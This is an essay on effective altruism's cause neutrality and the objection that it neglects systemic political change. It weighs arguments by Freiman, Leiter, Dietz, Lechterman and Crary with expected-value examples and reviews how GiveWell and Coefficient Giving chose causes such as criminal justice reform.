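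A drawback of Berkey's reply is that the more kinds of value and evidence effective altruism accepts, the less it can object to. Lim argues that its members can't welcome every moral view and then call other people's giving ineffective. Their usual example is the guide dog, which costs $40,000 to $50,000 to train and provide, while preventing a case of blindness from trachoma, an eye infection, costs $20 to $100. In Lim's view, the guide-dog donor may just have different values. That seems right if the movement has no view about what is good, but the objection is weaker against MacAskill's version, which counts everyone's wellbeing equally, because the same money could prevent at least 400 people from going blind.

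If Berkey is right that the method has room for politics, the remaining dispute is whether a person usually does more good by contributing to a reform than by giving to a charity.

### Freiman's lake

Freiman argues that political activism usually does less good than giving to effective charities. He adapts Singer's case of the child in the pond to one where hundreds of children are drowning in an enormous lake and the community is organising volunteers to put a fence round it. A volunteer can help build the fence, or she can serve as a lifeguard and save several children. Freiman stipulates that her help with the fence would make no real difference, because there will be either too few builders even with her or more than enough without her. She should therefore spend all her volunteering hours as a lifeguard. He thinks that giving to malaria charities is like being a lifeguard, and that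 most political activism is like joining the builders.

The strong version of the root-cause claim is that people should devote all their charitable resources to changing institutions. Freiman answers that this would forbid freeing a wrongly convicted prisoner, since freeing one person does nothing about the causes of wrongful convictions. It would also rule out free school lunches, he says, a political measure that relieves poverty without ending it. He quotes the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought it would be "grotesque" to refuse to help poor people because one's real objection is to the system that made them poor.

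The counterexamples refute the strong version whether or not anyone holds it. Freiman says that, as far as he can tell, nobody does. Leiter does state it in a blog post, though only in a passing remark about a student's project.

Under the moderate version, people need only devote some of their effort to root causes. Freiman replies with the example of Harriet, a heart surgeon who operates for free. Suppose the best way to improve medical care is to elect better politicians. If Harriet takes time off to study the candidates and vote, a patient dies, and her vote won't change the result. Freiman concludes that she should spend all her charitable time operating, and that the moderate critics are also wrong, because they would have people divert part of their effort from saving lives to a project where it makes no difference.

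#### What if every donor did the same?

Leiter makes a better argument in *Why Marxism Still Does Not Need Normative Theory* (2015) than on his blog. He asks what would happen if everyone persuaded by Singer gave all their money and time to radical political change, and he thinks this would raise human wellbeing far more than charity ever could. Donors who calculate the effect of one contribution at a time will never find this out, and he complains that their reasoning guarantees the existing system survives.

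Freiman reads this as a rule to do whatever would be best if everyone, or nearly everyone, did it. He grants for the sake of argument that ending capitalism would reduce misery, but says it doesn't follow that one person should join the effort whatever others are doing. A volunteer who works on the fence alone saves nobody, and she isn't needed if hundreds of builders have already come. He answers the complaint that the results would be terrible if everyone reasoned like this by saying that we would starve if everyone became a neurosurgeon, and that this is no objection to becoming one.

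He also puts the burden of proof on the radicals. By the figures he cites, GiveWell will save over 200,000 lives with $2 billion, and he asks for evidence that anti-capitalist politics would have done more with the money.

This is a good answer to a rule that ignores other people's behaviour. But Leiter also suggested that donors help others to organise, and the lake example leaves out organisers. Suppose the fence needs 100 builders, everyone knows that 80 are coming, and a finished fence would save 500 children. One extra volunteer would save no one. A volunteer who brings 19 friends would save all 500, whereas the same 20 people would save 60 if each saved 3 as a lifeguard. So Leiter's argument works for someone who can change what many other people do, but it gives much less guidance to someone who can only give money.

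### When one more builder matters

The weakest part of Freiman's case is the stipulation that an extra builder changes nothing. A real volunteer seldom knows how many others will turn up. Even if she is almost certain that she won't make the difference, she may still do more good by building if enough children depend on the fence.

In the next table, the numbers stay the same (100 builders needed, 500 children saved by the fence, 3 saved by a lifeguard), but her beliefs about the others vary. Where she gives a range, she thinks every number in it is equally likely.

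| Other builders she expects | Chance that she completes the crew | Children saved, on average, if she builds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 80 | 0 | 0 | Lifeguard |
| Between 50 and 149 | 1 in 100 | 5 | Builder |
| Between 0 and 499 | 1 in 500 | 1 | Lifeguard |
| Exactly 200 | 0 | 0 | Lifeguard |

In the second row, she will probably waste her day, but building is still the better bet. The break-even chance is 3 in 500.

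Some projects have no threshold, because extra help makes them finish sooner. Suppose 50 children drown every day until the fence is complete. With a crew of 10, one person's day of work finishes the fence a tenth of a day sooner, which saves 5 children. With a crew of 50, it saves 1 child. A volunteer who could save 3 children a day as a lifeguard should build if there are 16 or fewer other builders, and otherwise guard the lake. This is the usual argument for working on neglected problems, and here it favours the root cause as long as few people are working on it.

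Freiman accepts part of this argument. In a footnote, he says that someone could have good reason to join a revolution near its tipping point if she had strong grounds to think it would do good, but that people will rarely be in that position. That understates the exception, because a contributor can have good reason to join without knowing that the tipping point is near, if her chance of making the difference is large enough for what is at stake.

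With the correction, a swing-state vote does about as much good as giving $1,100 to malaria programmes, if the better presidential candidate would prevent a million deaths abroad. That is equivalent to saving a tenth of a life, so Harriet should still operate rather than vote. But someone who would otherwise have spent the hour earning $50 for those programmes does around 20 times as much good by voting, if they are right about which candidate is better.

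His argument therefore refutes the claim that everyone must give something to root causes. It doesn't show that people who give to political causes are usually making a mistake. Whether they are depends on each campaign's chance of success and how much is at stake.

#### Which reforms are worth trying

Freiman's own advice on reform relies on estimates of this kind. He rejects anti-capitalist revolution as hopeless. He is nearly as pessimistic about large reforms he would like, such as replacing America's pay-as-you-go Social Security pensions with genuine savings, because voters notice when their benefits fall and punish the politicians responsible. He recommends more public money for pandemic prevention because Covid cost the United States about $16 trillion by the estimate he cites, the field is underfunded, and hardly any voter would notice a slightly different federal budget. This is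 close to Hanson's advice to pull the rope sideways.

But pandemic lobbying is still political work, in which many people contribute to one decision, and a donor can't be sure that her gift will change that decision either. If her gift can be worthwhile because it slightly raises the odds of a valuable result, the same may be true of gifts to other campaigns. Freiman has to compare the odds before he can dismiss those gifts.

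The same test applies to Gabriel's trade figures. Suppose a reform would recover 1 per cent of the $100 billion a year for ten years, or $10 billion in all, and that a fifth of it, $2 billion, would reach households as poor as those GiveDirectly helps. A $1 million grant that just meets GiveWell's current bar does as much good as giving poor households $6 million in cash. Spending the $1 million on a trade campaign would do more good if it raised the chance of reform by more than 0.3 percentage points. As Gabriel says, a small chance can be enough, but nobody has shown that $1 million would raise the chance of reform by even that much.

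The expected value of working for revolution is much harder to estimate. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection* says the comparison with bed nets depends on how much one person can contribute, how likely socialism is to happen and to work, and how much better it would be. The commenter thinks that people who help start a movement probably do more than those who join at the end. That may be true, but most people who start revolutionary movements never come close to a revolution, and some successful revolutions have been disastrous. A donor who includes the possible harm may find that the expected value is negative, even if the hoped-for gain is large.

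### Dietz's two donors

In *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations* (2019), the philosopher Alexander Dietz accepts Berkey's advice to individuals but looks for the fault elsewhere. He imagines two effective altruists who can each give to GiveDirectly or to a group lobbying to remove restrictions on immigration. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. The campaign succeeds if both donors fund it, lifting millions of people out of poverty, but fails if only one does.

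Suppose two donors both give to GiveDirectly. Each has done the most good she could, given what the other did, because switching alone would have achieved nothing. Yet together they have helped two people, when they could have helped millions if both had switched. Broi's example of Alice and Bob, written in response to Dietz, has the same structure.

Dietz concludes that effective altruism is incomplete rather than mistaken. Each person should do the most good she can, and the group also has its own obligation to do the most good it can. These obligations never conflict. If the group has produced the best result it could, no member could have produced a better one by acting differently, because then the group could have done better too.

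He anticipates the question of how a group's duty could affect what any member does. His answer is team reasoning, in which a person asks "What should we do?" and then does her part. Cautious team reasoners can do their part only if they expect the others to do theirs. Freiman objects that this leaves the problem unsolved, since nobody has given the donors a reason to expect that others will do their part.

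Donors who reason by expected value have less of a problem than either philosopher suggests. Like Alice, each can support the campaign without being confident that the other will. If the campaign would lift 2 million people out of poverty, a chance of more than 1 in 2 million of making it succeed has a higher expected value than lifting one person out of poverty for certain.

The problem is more serious when thousands of donors are involved and the gain is smaller. Suppose a reform needs gifts from all 2,000 members of a group and would do only twice as much good as their separate gifts. A donor who completes the total achieves as much as 4,000 separate gifts would, so she should join if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 4,000 chance that all the others will. But even if each of the other 1,999 is 99 per cent likely to give, independently of the rest, the chance that they all do is about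 1 in 500 million. Talking to each other won't easily make them reliable enough.

Dietz is unsure whether effective altruists have missed any actual opportunity of this kind. Members of Giving What We Can had donated about $25 million when he wrote, and he finds it hard to say whether that money could have changed the Brexit referendum or the 2016 American presidential election, since Hillary Clinton's campaign lost despite outspending Donald Trump's by about $370 million. He thinks the risk of missing one will grow with the movement, because its preference for neglected causes steers it away from politics. Chappell is less worried, because he expects that large funders would pay for a reform if they saw compelling evidence for it, and that small donors would start organising on the EA Forum.

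### Refundable pledges

Freiman answers Dietz with a type of contract that the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998 as a way to pay for things that benefit everyone. An organiser asks for pledges of $5,000 to an immigration campaign and sets a target of $10 million, which Freiman assumes is enough to pass the reform. If the pledges reach the target, the campaign gets the money. If they fall short, every donor gets her $5,000 back plus a $200 bonus.

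A donor who expects the appeal to fail should pledge, because she will end up with $5,200 for GiveDirectly instead of $5,000. As the total approaches the target, her reason to pledge becomes the growing chance that her money will complete it. Donors don't have to trust one another or think as a team. The organiser can close the list at the 2,000th pledge, so no one's money is surplus. Freiman adds that if leaders of the movement could run such a contract and don't, they fall short of the ordinary standard of doing the most good they can.

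The lake example does not include his second reason for pledging, which is that the donor's contribution has a chance, well short of certainty, of being decisive in producing a large result. If that is a good reason to sign a contract, it can also be a good reason to join the builders.

The contract is a clever way to overcome mistrust, and the bonuses are less of an obstacle than they seem. An appeal that stopped at 1,999 pledges would cost the organiser $399,800 in bonuses, but effective altruists would give those to charity too, so most of the money would still do some good. An organiser would need a large reserve, which a foundation could provide.

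Real campaigns raise a harder problem because nobody knows what the target should be. The contract can guarantee $10 million, but it can't guarantee that a law will pass. Spending $10 million at GiveWell's current bar would avert about 900 deaths. If a reform would save 5,000 lives, the campaign is better only if the money raises the reform's chance of passing by more than 18 percentage points. Few political donations can be relied on to do that, and Clinton's defeat is a reminder that money often doesn't secure a win. Opponents can also see a public pledge total and raise more money in response. And a campaign may need money in the week when a bill comes up, before pledges have reached the target.

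Refundable pledges should work best for a step with a known price. In many American states, for example, campaigners can put a question on the ballot by collecting a legally required number of signatures, and firms will quote a price for collecting them. Refundable pledges could pay for that stage, and a separate appeal could fund the campaign to win the vote. Lawyers' fees for a particular case are similar. For anything larger, one foundation willing to pay the whole sum is a simpler solution to the donors' coordination problem, although it also has to guess whether the sum is enough.

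### Movements that stay with one cause

Gabriel has an objection to cause neutrality that neither Berkey's reply nor a contract answers. Effective altruists aim to move on when the evidence changes or when others take up a problem. But the campaigns against slavery and for civil rights began with small groups who stayed committed to one goal. Gabriel thinks this commitment helped them build specialist knowledge, keep improving their message and win admiration for their integrity. In his view, it also kept them pressing when the odds turned against them, so they noticed opportunities that others would have missed. He suggests that donors who want systemic change should start from the goal of fair global institutions and work backwards to what would bring them about.

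Gabriel's examples are weaker evidence than they look, because he chose movements that won. Many groups have been just as devoted to causes that failed or deserved to fail. Kingdon's research supports him better, since the people who benefit when a policy window opens have usually worked on their proposal for years.

Gabriel's remedy is a division of labour in which effective altruists value committed partisan organisations and work with them where their goals overlap. A donor can follow that advice and remain cause-neutral by choosing a cause by its estimated impact and then funding people who would not leave it.

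A cause-neutral donor also has reason not to leave a campaign too early. Suppose a campaign costs $1 million a year for ten years and is certain to save 2,000 lives when it finishes. At the start it costs $5,000 per life, so a donor who can save lives elsewhere for $4,000 should decline. After eight years only $2 million remains to be paid, so finishing costs $1,000 per life, and leaving for the $4,000 alternative would be a mistake by her own standard.

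## Arguments from citizenship, democracy and justice

Some objections to cause neutrality don't depend on how much good political work does, so they would still apply even if bed nets were proven to do more good per dollar than any political campaign. Citizens may owe political effort to the people their government harms. Private donors may lack the authority to decide which public problems come first. The philosopher Alice Crary denies that anyone can rank problems from a neutral standpoint.

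### Responsibility for what a government does

Freiman thinks activism usually does less good than effective charity, but he defends the priority on impact only as an account of beneficence, the duty to help others. He accepts that people have other duties, such as keeping promises, and mentions two that might require political work. Citing the political theorist Eric Beerbohm, he allows that people may have to work against unjust institutions to avoid complicity in what those institutions do. He also allows, citing Jeremy Waldron, that people may owe others political participation in return for theirs. He sets both aside as separate questions.

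This protects his argument but also narrows it. A woman who campaigns against her government's treatment of prisoners may do less good than she could, but she may not be making a mistake if she acts because she shares responsibility for that treatment.

How demanding such a duty can be depends on whether responsibility is divided among citizens. Suppose a government wrongfully causes 10,000 deaths, 250 million adult citizens share responsibility equally, and a death a citizen shares responsibility for counts 100 times as much as one she merely fails to prevent. Her share is 1/25,000 of a death, which counts as much as 1/250 of a preventable death. That is about $44 at GiveWell's current bar, so the duty would take about an hour of her time. If responsibility doesn't divide, and each citizen answers for all 10,000 deaths, the duty would take over everyone's life, which is hard to believe.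 An official who helped carry out the policy has a much larger share of the responsibility than an ordinary citizen.

Citizens' complicity in harmful policies gives little support to choosing causes by political salience. Theodore Lechterman's *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (2020) lists international policies that hold back poor countries, including farm subsidies in rich countries and trading rules that let dictators profit from their subjects' natural resources. Such policies seldom lead the news. A citizen who wanted to end her complicity would have to look for harms that get little coverage, and many of the victims would be foreigners.

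A duty of reciprocity is also modest. If other citizens vote, sit on juries and go to school board meetings, a fair return is to do about as much. Jury service would help fulfil this duty regardless of which issues were in the news, but a gift to a malaria charity can't, because it benefits different people.

### The duty to vote well

Julia Maskivker, whose argument Freiman discusses at length, derives a duty to vote well from beneficence. She holds that people must do their part in joint efforts that help others, provided the burden on them is reasonable, even if their own part makes little or no difference. They should recycle, for example, because recycling works when many people do it, and they should likewise vote well because good government depends on many people doing so. Giving to charity doesn't excuse them from this duty, any more than it excuses them from paying their debts.

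Freiman first replies that malaria prevention is also a beneficial collective activity, so a donation should satisfy the duty. Maskivker answers that voting is essential because governments have more power over people's lives than any other institution. Freiman then returns to his example of children drowning in a lake. A volunteer lifeguard saves a child on Monday. The fence will be finished on Tuesday and already has enough builders, so one more would only give somebody a longer break. He and Jason Brennan had argued earlier that she may keep saving children instead of helping with the fence, but he now argues that it would be wrong for her to stop.

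Freiman is right about the volunteer, but most voters aren't in her position. His rule covers only the resources a person sets aside for helping. In his example, someone who sets aside 10 per cent should spend all of it where it does the most good. If she votes in an hour she would have spent watching television, she takes nothing away from saving children. Learning enough to vote well might take ten hours every two years, or five hours a year, compared with the 200 working hours in a tenth of a full-time job. She can easily find those five hours outside the 200.

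Maskivker and Freiman can both be right about most people. They disagree about someone who has already committed every spare hour to saving lives, and about elections where the vote can't matter, which excludes close races. Even if Maskivker is right, the duty she defends concerns how to vote, so it doesn't require anyone to give money to a politically prominent cause.

### Money that may not be the donor's to give

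Lechterman raises the harder problem of whether donors rightfully own the money they give. People can normally give their property to whomever they like, on whatever conditions. But someone who acquired it through injustice should stop the injustice and compensate the victims, and returning what is theirs isn't altruism. Given the violent history of international development and the unfairness of present institutions, he doubts that much of what the world's rich possess is unambiguously their own. If he is right, effective altruism could still be the right theory of how to give away legitimate wealth, but it would apply to little of what the rich possess.

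The size of the debt matters. Lechterman cites the philosopher Thomas Pogge's estimate that changeable features of global institutions deprive the world's poor of nearly $1 trillion a year. If a billion people in rich countries owed that in equal shares, each would owe about $1,000 a year. For a donor who earns $60,000 and gives away a tenth, that is a sixth of what she gives. Past wrongs would add to the debt, and the richest people presumably owe far more than an equal share.

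A donor who accepts the debt should not repay it out of her giving, because children would then go without bed nets to cover what she owes. The debt is a claim on everything she has, including the $54,000 she keeps, so she can repay it from that money and leave her charitable budget alone. This works only while the debt is small. If Lechterman is right about how little is legitimately hers, the debt could exceed anything she would ever have given.

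A donor who owes a debt to people wronged by rich countries can't repay it in whatever way does the most good. Someone who owes a neighbour $50 may not buy him a bed net instead, however useful the net would be. Unconditional cash for poor households comes closest to repayment, although the households that receive it may not be the ones that rich countries wronged. Lechterman adds that even a cash programme treats people as inferiors if foreign donors bypass the local democratic process to set it up. The debt argument therefore exempts some money from cause neutrality, but it doesn't change how a donor should rank causes when giving the rest.

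### Private money and public decisions

Democracy requires people to decide public matters together, on equal terms. *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it* (Lechterman, 2022) argues that philanthropy lets people with money decide these matters privately. Lechterman thinks societies should provide poverty relief, basic education and policing more or less entirely through public institutions, because people's standing as free and equal citizens depends on controlling these services. He thinks philanthropy suits goods that citizens reasonably disagree about, such as art and religion, and groups that need independence from the government.

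A donor who applied this argument directly would nearly reverse the cause-neutral ranking and fund a choir before a clinic. Lechterman doesn't go that far. He would not ban private giving for poverty or illness, because a ban could be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. He wants such help to be temporary and to strengthen governments so that they can take over.

In *Critical Dialogue*, an exchange of book reviews with Lechterman, the political theorist Saunders-Hastings argues that the relationships created by giving can undermine democratic equality. This happens when donors usurp control over matters of common concern or exercise paternalistic control over the people they help, even if those people accept the gift freely. Discussion among donors doesn't solve this. She describes giving circles, whose members pool their money and choose causes together, as "highly deliberative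 aristocratic" bodies, and that description would also fit the EA Forum.

Lechterman objects that she needs a principle for distinguishing public matters from private ones. She replies that nobody can settle this before hearing from the people affected. A gallery's name may seem a private matter, but by 2022 the Sackler name had plausibly become a public one because the family's company sold the opioid OxyContin.

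Both theories assume that the public could otherwise make the decision. Saunders-Hastings points out that where government is unresponsive, private provision may take little control away from citizens. Lechterman accepts that such conditions can justify exceptions, but thinks that donors then take on democratic duties, such as giving the people affected real input and oversight.

GiveWell's bed net grant in the DRC fills a funding gap, so it overrides no decision by Congolese voters. But it creates dependence, because GiveWell will supply most of the money for the next round. Lechterman would call this domination, because donors who can withdraw essential help whenever they choose have power over the recipients even if they never use it. Long commitments and an agreed plan for handing over to the health ministry would reduce that power. They would also make it harder for donors to move their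 money when the estimates change, so cause neutrality and respect for recipients can conflict here.

The public that lives with the results of a donation has the best claim to be heard, so deferring to democracy doesn't mean deferring to the donor's own democracy. American voters and newspapers, for example, have no authority over what Congolese children need.

The same objection applies more strongly to political giving. Lechterman describes how large American foundations, including those of Bill and Melinda Gates and the Walton family, spent almost two decades promoting market-style reforms of public schools. Surveys found that ordinary Americans were much less keen on these reforms than the wealthy. He compares using wealth to win such an argument to shouting down opponents at a town hall meeting. A donor who moves her money from bed nets to a partisan cause at home is open to this objection,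 because more of her fellow citizens disagree with her and many of them can't match her spending.

He suggests ways around it. Donors could help poor people to organise and speak for themselves, or oppose other powerful interests, such as tobacco companies marketing in poor countries. Governments could give every citizen an equal voucher to donate, and sell extra vouchers at rising prices.

#### Asking likely recipients

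GiveWell has tried to learn what recipients themselves would choose. In 2019 it paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people in Ghana and Kenya who resembled the recipients of its top charities. According to *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, the researchers interviewed 1,820 people on low incomes, first asking what they would pay for a lower risk of death for themselves or their children. Someone who would pay $70 to cut a risk by 1 in 1,000, for example, implicitly values preventing one death at $70,000. After adjustment for local prices, the estimates ranged from $66,795 to $90,453.

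The researchers also asked people to choose, as a decision-maker would, between programmes that save younger or older people, and between programmes that save lives or give cash. Respondents strongly preferred to save the young. IDinsight's *Using people's preferences and values to inform funding decisions* reports that they placed more value on saving lives relative to giving cash, and on young children relative to older people, than GiveWell had assumed. GiveWell changed its model, and later combined the survey results with donors' preferences and proxies for its staff's views, so recipients' preferences are one input among several.

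The US Department of Transportation values a life at $13.7 million, so the survey's estimates, taken at face value, would make an American life worth 150 to 200 lives in Ghana or Kenya. That gap mostly reflects how much money people in each country have. A neutral donor should therefore use the survey only for the rate at which poor people trade lives against income.

On that measure, the survey supports bed nets. If a dollar buys 2.5 times as much in Ghana and Kenya as in the United States, the lowest estimate is about $27,000 at market exchange rates, well above the $11,000 it costs to avert a death at GiveWell's current bar. By their own valuations, people like those surveyed would rather have the money spent on saving a life than shared out in cash.

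The questions were hypothetical, however, and some respondents wouldn't trade at all. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, which describes a grant for a new survey, lists as one limitation of the old survey that about 38 per cent of respondents chose averting child deaths. Their answers set no clear upper limit on the value of a child's life.

The survey was also limited to deaths and income. Lechterman cites interviews with 60,000 poor people in 50 countries, published as *Voices of the Poor*. By one scholar's reading, powerlessness, shame and humiliation troubled these people more than physical hardship. The two findings are compatible, because a mother may resent officials' contempt and still put her child's survival first. But recipients can rank only the options they are offered. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study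 in shifting power* summarises this as "Prioritisation is power". A survey gives respondents influence over the priorities but no right to overrule them.

### What a democracy ought to notice

Defenders of salience could argue that some matters deserve public attention whatever the estimates of their impact show. Siegel (2021), in *Salience principles for democracy*, develops this idea for journalism. Under her importance principle, editors should make salient whatever is important for the public to know, rather than whatever will attract readers. But democracy depends on people absorbing important news that many of them have no interest in. She therefore proposes selecting and framing stories so that readers see themselves and their fellow citizens as having a stake in public affairs and a say in them.

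Siegel applies this to elections, the accountability of powerful people, and loss of life. After a 1977 flood in Kansas City, the *Star* wrote mainly about property damage in a shopping district, and less about the 25 people who died, eight of them Black residents. The *Call*, which had more credibility with Black readers, ran stories and photographs of the eight. It also reported that 25 horses had drowned at a club where some 250 young people had learned to ride. Siegel thinks coverage like the *Call*'s supports political equality, because people are more likely to trust fellow citizens with decisions if those citizens can recognise what they have lost.

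Her principles are a standard for judging the news, and much of the news fails it. Her argument gives no support to a problem that leads the headlines because it is exciting.

Siegel's norms apply to editors, and through them to readers' attention, but not to donations. Someone can follow city hall closely and give all her money to malaria charities. Attention matters to accountability because officials have little reason to fear exposure if voters don't care. In 2020 Mark Meadows, President Trump's chief of staff, dismissed violations of the Hatch Act, which limits officials' campaigning, on the grounds that nobody outside Washington cared. If every effective altruist stopped following politics, officials would have slightly less to fear, which is a reason to read the newspaper. A donor could also fund local reporting, which Siegel says lowers the cost of local government and helps prevent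 corruption, but she would have to compare it with her other options.

Siegel's idea of a public is wider than a nation. Following the philosopher John Dewey, she counts people as a public when the same decisions affect them, as when factories in Germany and England harmed people's health in Norway and Sweden. But her principles concern people who can take part in politics. Freiman notes that animals, the global poor and future generations have little or no political power in a country like the United States. American agricultural policy can affect a deer with screwworm, for example, but the deer has no say in it. A democracy could pay proper attention to its own affairs and still overlook most of those whom a cause-neutral donor takes into account.

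### Whether the impartial standpoint is neutral

Civic duties, debts and respect for recipients all limit what cause neutrality governs or how a donor should act on it, but Crary's objection would rule it out altogether. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary (2021) attacks what she calls effective altruism's "god's eye" view of morality, in which people set aside their own attachments and judge from no particular standpoint. She draws on Philippa Foot, Iris Murdoch and other Oxford philosophers to argue that values are part of the social world and that only someone with the right sensitivities can see them. For example, someone who has lived with a certain kind of insult may recognise it where a detached observer hears a joke. If so, people who set aside every perspective lose evidence as well as bias.

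On Crary's view, acting rightly means responding justly to the circumstances. Sometimes that requires promoting people's wellbeing, and sometimes giving them what they are owed. When justice comes first, she denies that an outcome with less wellbeing is morally worse for that reason. She concludes that effective altruists' talk of doing "the most good" is confused.

She also argues that the supposedly neutral view has political leanings, because it favours work that has easily measured results and is acceptable to existing institutions. Her main example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities by effective altruist methods. Of the eight farm animal groups it recommended in 2019, six worked mainly to improve conditions within industrial farming and two to replace it. She thinks such ratings undervalue vegan groups that work through churches and markets in Black and Brown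 neighbourhoods in the United States, and activists resisting factory farms in poorer countries. She adds that the movement thrives by encouraging people to take well-paid jobs in business and finance and give away the money, without asking how they came to have so much.

A neutral donor can accept the point about measurement. Singer estimated a one-year return of 580 per cent on Oxfam's campaign to persuade Ghana's government to spend oil revenue on small farmers. Lechterman replies that the success rested on decades of building expertise and partnerships, that it would be worth much less if the next budget reversed it, and that even a failed campaign might have strengthened a valuable international norm. The estimate left out all of these, and a neutral donor can respond by improving it. The count of six groups out of eight is weaker evidence of bias, since improving conditions might do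 more good. Crary herself accepts that such reforms can spare many animals pain and might even hasten the end of factory farming.

She expects the reply that effective altruists can simply improve their methods, and rejects it. She argues that better methods would still judge attempts to change a society's norms by their causal effects, which she thinks is the wrong standard. Leiter, by contrast, called the institutional critique "the really decisive one" in *Against Effective Altruism* (Leiter Reports, 2021).

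People still have to compare options even if they need an engaged perspective to see what matters. A former slaughterhouse worker may understand the cruelty there better than any analyst, but she must still decide whether to spend her Saturdays at an animal sanctuary or on a campaign. Crary also compares options by their consequences when she says that only efforts informed by the political and economic forces behind factory farming have "a shot at being more than accidentally effective".

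Her argument does show that a group of similar people may miss things while believing itself impartial. GiveWell's values differed from those of likely recipients until it paid someone to ask them what they valued. She is also right that neutral giving has political effects, because donors who take the present distribution of wealth as given help to keep it in place. But giving to a prominent cause has political effects too, and these effects alone don't make either choice partisan. Some neutral causes also fit poorly with existing institutions. It is hard to raise money for wild animals, for example.

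A donor who finds these arguments partly convincing can treat the question as one of moral uncertainty, or doubt about which moral view is correct. Suppose that on her usual view, a dollar of unconditional cash does a sixth as much good as a dollar spent at GiveWell's bar. Suppose also that on the rival view, which treats the cash as repayment of a debt, it is worth three times as much as the GiveWell dollar. If she maximises expected value across the two views, she should choose the cash once she is more than about 29 per cent confident in the rival view. If the cash is worth ten times as much on that view, about 8 per cent is enough. Neither view determines how its values compare with the other's, so this method can give almost any answer.

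A donor could instead divide her giving in proportion to her confidence in each view. If she thought there was a 20 per cent chance that justice comes first, she would give a fifth of her money on that basis. This suits Crary's position better than an expected-value calculation, because someone who denies that "the most good" means anything can't assign the numbers to put into one.

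## What funders and organisations have done

Organisations that say they are cause neutral have directed billions of dollars over the past fifteen years, so their records can show how often they chose where the money went based on estimates of impact.

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, wrote on its blog that he thought the founder or president of a major foundation picks a few broad areas "from the heart", and that the staff then carefully research grants within them. Karnofsky guessed that most of the difference in how much good philanthropists do comes from the choice of area, which they question least. He proposed to study that choice, which he called strategic cause selection.

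Some of his criteria resembled scale and neglectedness. He also looked for problems with few "constituents", meaning people who can get a change for themselves by paying for it or pressuring the government. By that standard, helping Congolese children is a better choice than helping American pensioners, and helping deer is better than either. The criterion comes close to counting political salience against a cause, since people who can vote, lobby and get into the newspapers have less need of a philanthropist.

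In 2016, Michelle Hutchinson described Giving What We Can as cause neutral, although it recommended only poverty charities. Her test was whether an organisation would switch causes if it became convinced that this would do more good. She added that cause-neutral people can run an organisation that isn't cause neutral, if they would close it rather than redirect it. Giving What We Can has since passed her test, at least in part, because it now recommends funds for animal welfare and for reducing catastrophic risks as well as for global health.

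### How Coefficient Giving chooses

GiveWell tried out Karnofsky's idea through GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy in 2014 and Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

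Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes how the organisation now chooses causes. Staff have looked at hundreds since 2012, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms. They begin with expert interviews and background reading, then write a full literature review for the causes that still look promising. If an area seems to hold enough good opportunities, Coefficient commits to it for several years and hires someone to lead the work, but it will stay out if it can't find the right person.

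This research often finds that attention and need don't match. Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times as much research money, or 12 times as much per death. Lead poisoning causes more than 1.5 million deaths a year, yet philanthropists spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on it until Coefficient started a joint fund in 2024. The fund spent $42 million in its first year. Few people campaign about lead, so news coverage and party loyalty don't explain Coefficient's choice.

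Over the past decade Coefficient has come to put more weight on importance and less on tractability. It found that a problem that looks intractable in year two may be tractable by year five. The standard formula multiplies importance, neglectedness and tractability, so none can count for more than another. But if estimates of tractability are that unreliable, a funder should let them move its ranking less.

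### Criminal justice

Coefficient's first big effort in American politics was to reduce the number of people in prison. In *Our Writeup on Criminal Justice Reform*, Karnofsky (2014) accepted that some causes had higher stakes and others were more neglected. But this one seemed to have a window of opportunity, because budgets were tight, crime was low and conservatives had begun to support a reform that progressives had long wanted. His team also had leads on groups to fund.

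Soon afterwards, Karnofsky explained in *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas* how he compared this with other policies. He thought it inappropriate to pay much attention to what was in the news or before Congress, because a funder that commits to an area for years needs it to stay promising.

| Policy area | Situation at the time | Karnofsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Growing interest on the right as well as the left | The best window of opportunity, with many underfunded approaches |
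| Same-sex marriage | Public opinion moving fast | Close to won, so a new funder would add little |
| Surveillance | In the news after Edward Snowden's leaks | Probably crowded, with lower stakes |
| Marijuana | States changing their laws | Not very crowded, but smaller benefits |
| Letting more people move to rich countries for work | Immigration fiercely contested, but the gains to migrants rarely discussed | Enormous stakes, with an uncertain role for a new funder |
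| Improving democracy | Congress deeply polarised | An enormous problem, but unclear which reforms would help |
| Zoning reform | Hardly anyone working on it | Some interest, but a lower priority |

Prominence alone did not qualify or disqualify a subject, and a neutral donor should treat prominence this way. But the comparison was narrower than cause neutrality requires, because it covered only American policies and left out alternatives such as bed nets.

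In November 2021, Robinson and Berger announced in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* that Coefficient's programme would become a separate fund called Just Impact, with about $50 million to last three and a half years. The programme had made hundreds of grants worth more than $130 million over six years. They praised the team's work but said that GiveWell's top charities could use large sums more cost-effectively than programmes for citizens of rich countries.

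#### What it cost

The programme's head, Chloe Cockburn, said in a 2020 interview that the organisation rated the work about a quarter as valuable as donations to GiveWell's top charities, though her own estimate was higher. Sempere (2022) cites the interview in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*. If the organisation's figure was right, the $130 million did as much good as $32.5 million given to those charities. At GiveWell's 2020 estimate of about $4,500 per death averted, the remaining $97.5 million could have averted about 21,700 deaths.

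That judgement relies partly on hindsight. In 2014 nobody knew that GiveWell would find so many good uses for money, and the money spent on prisons might otherwise have gone unspent for years.

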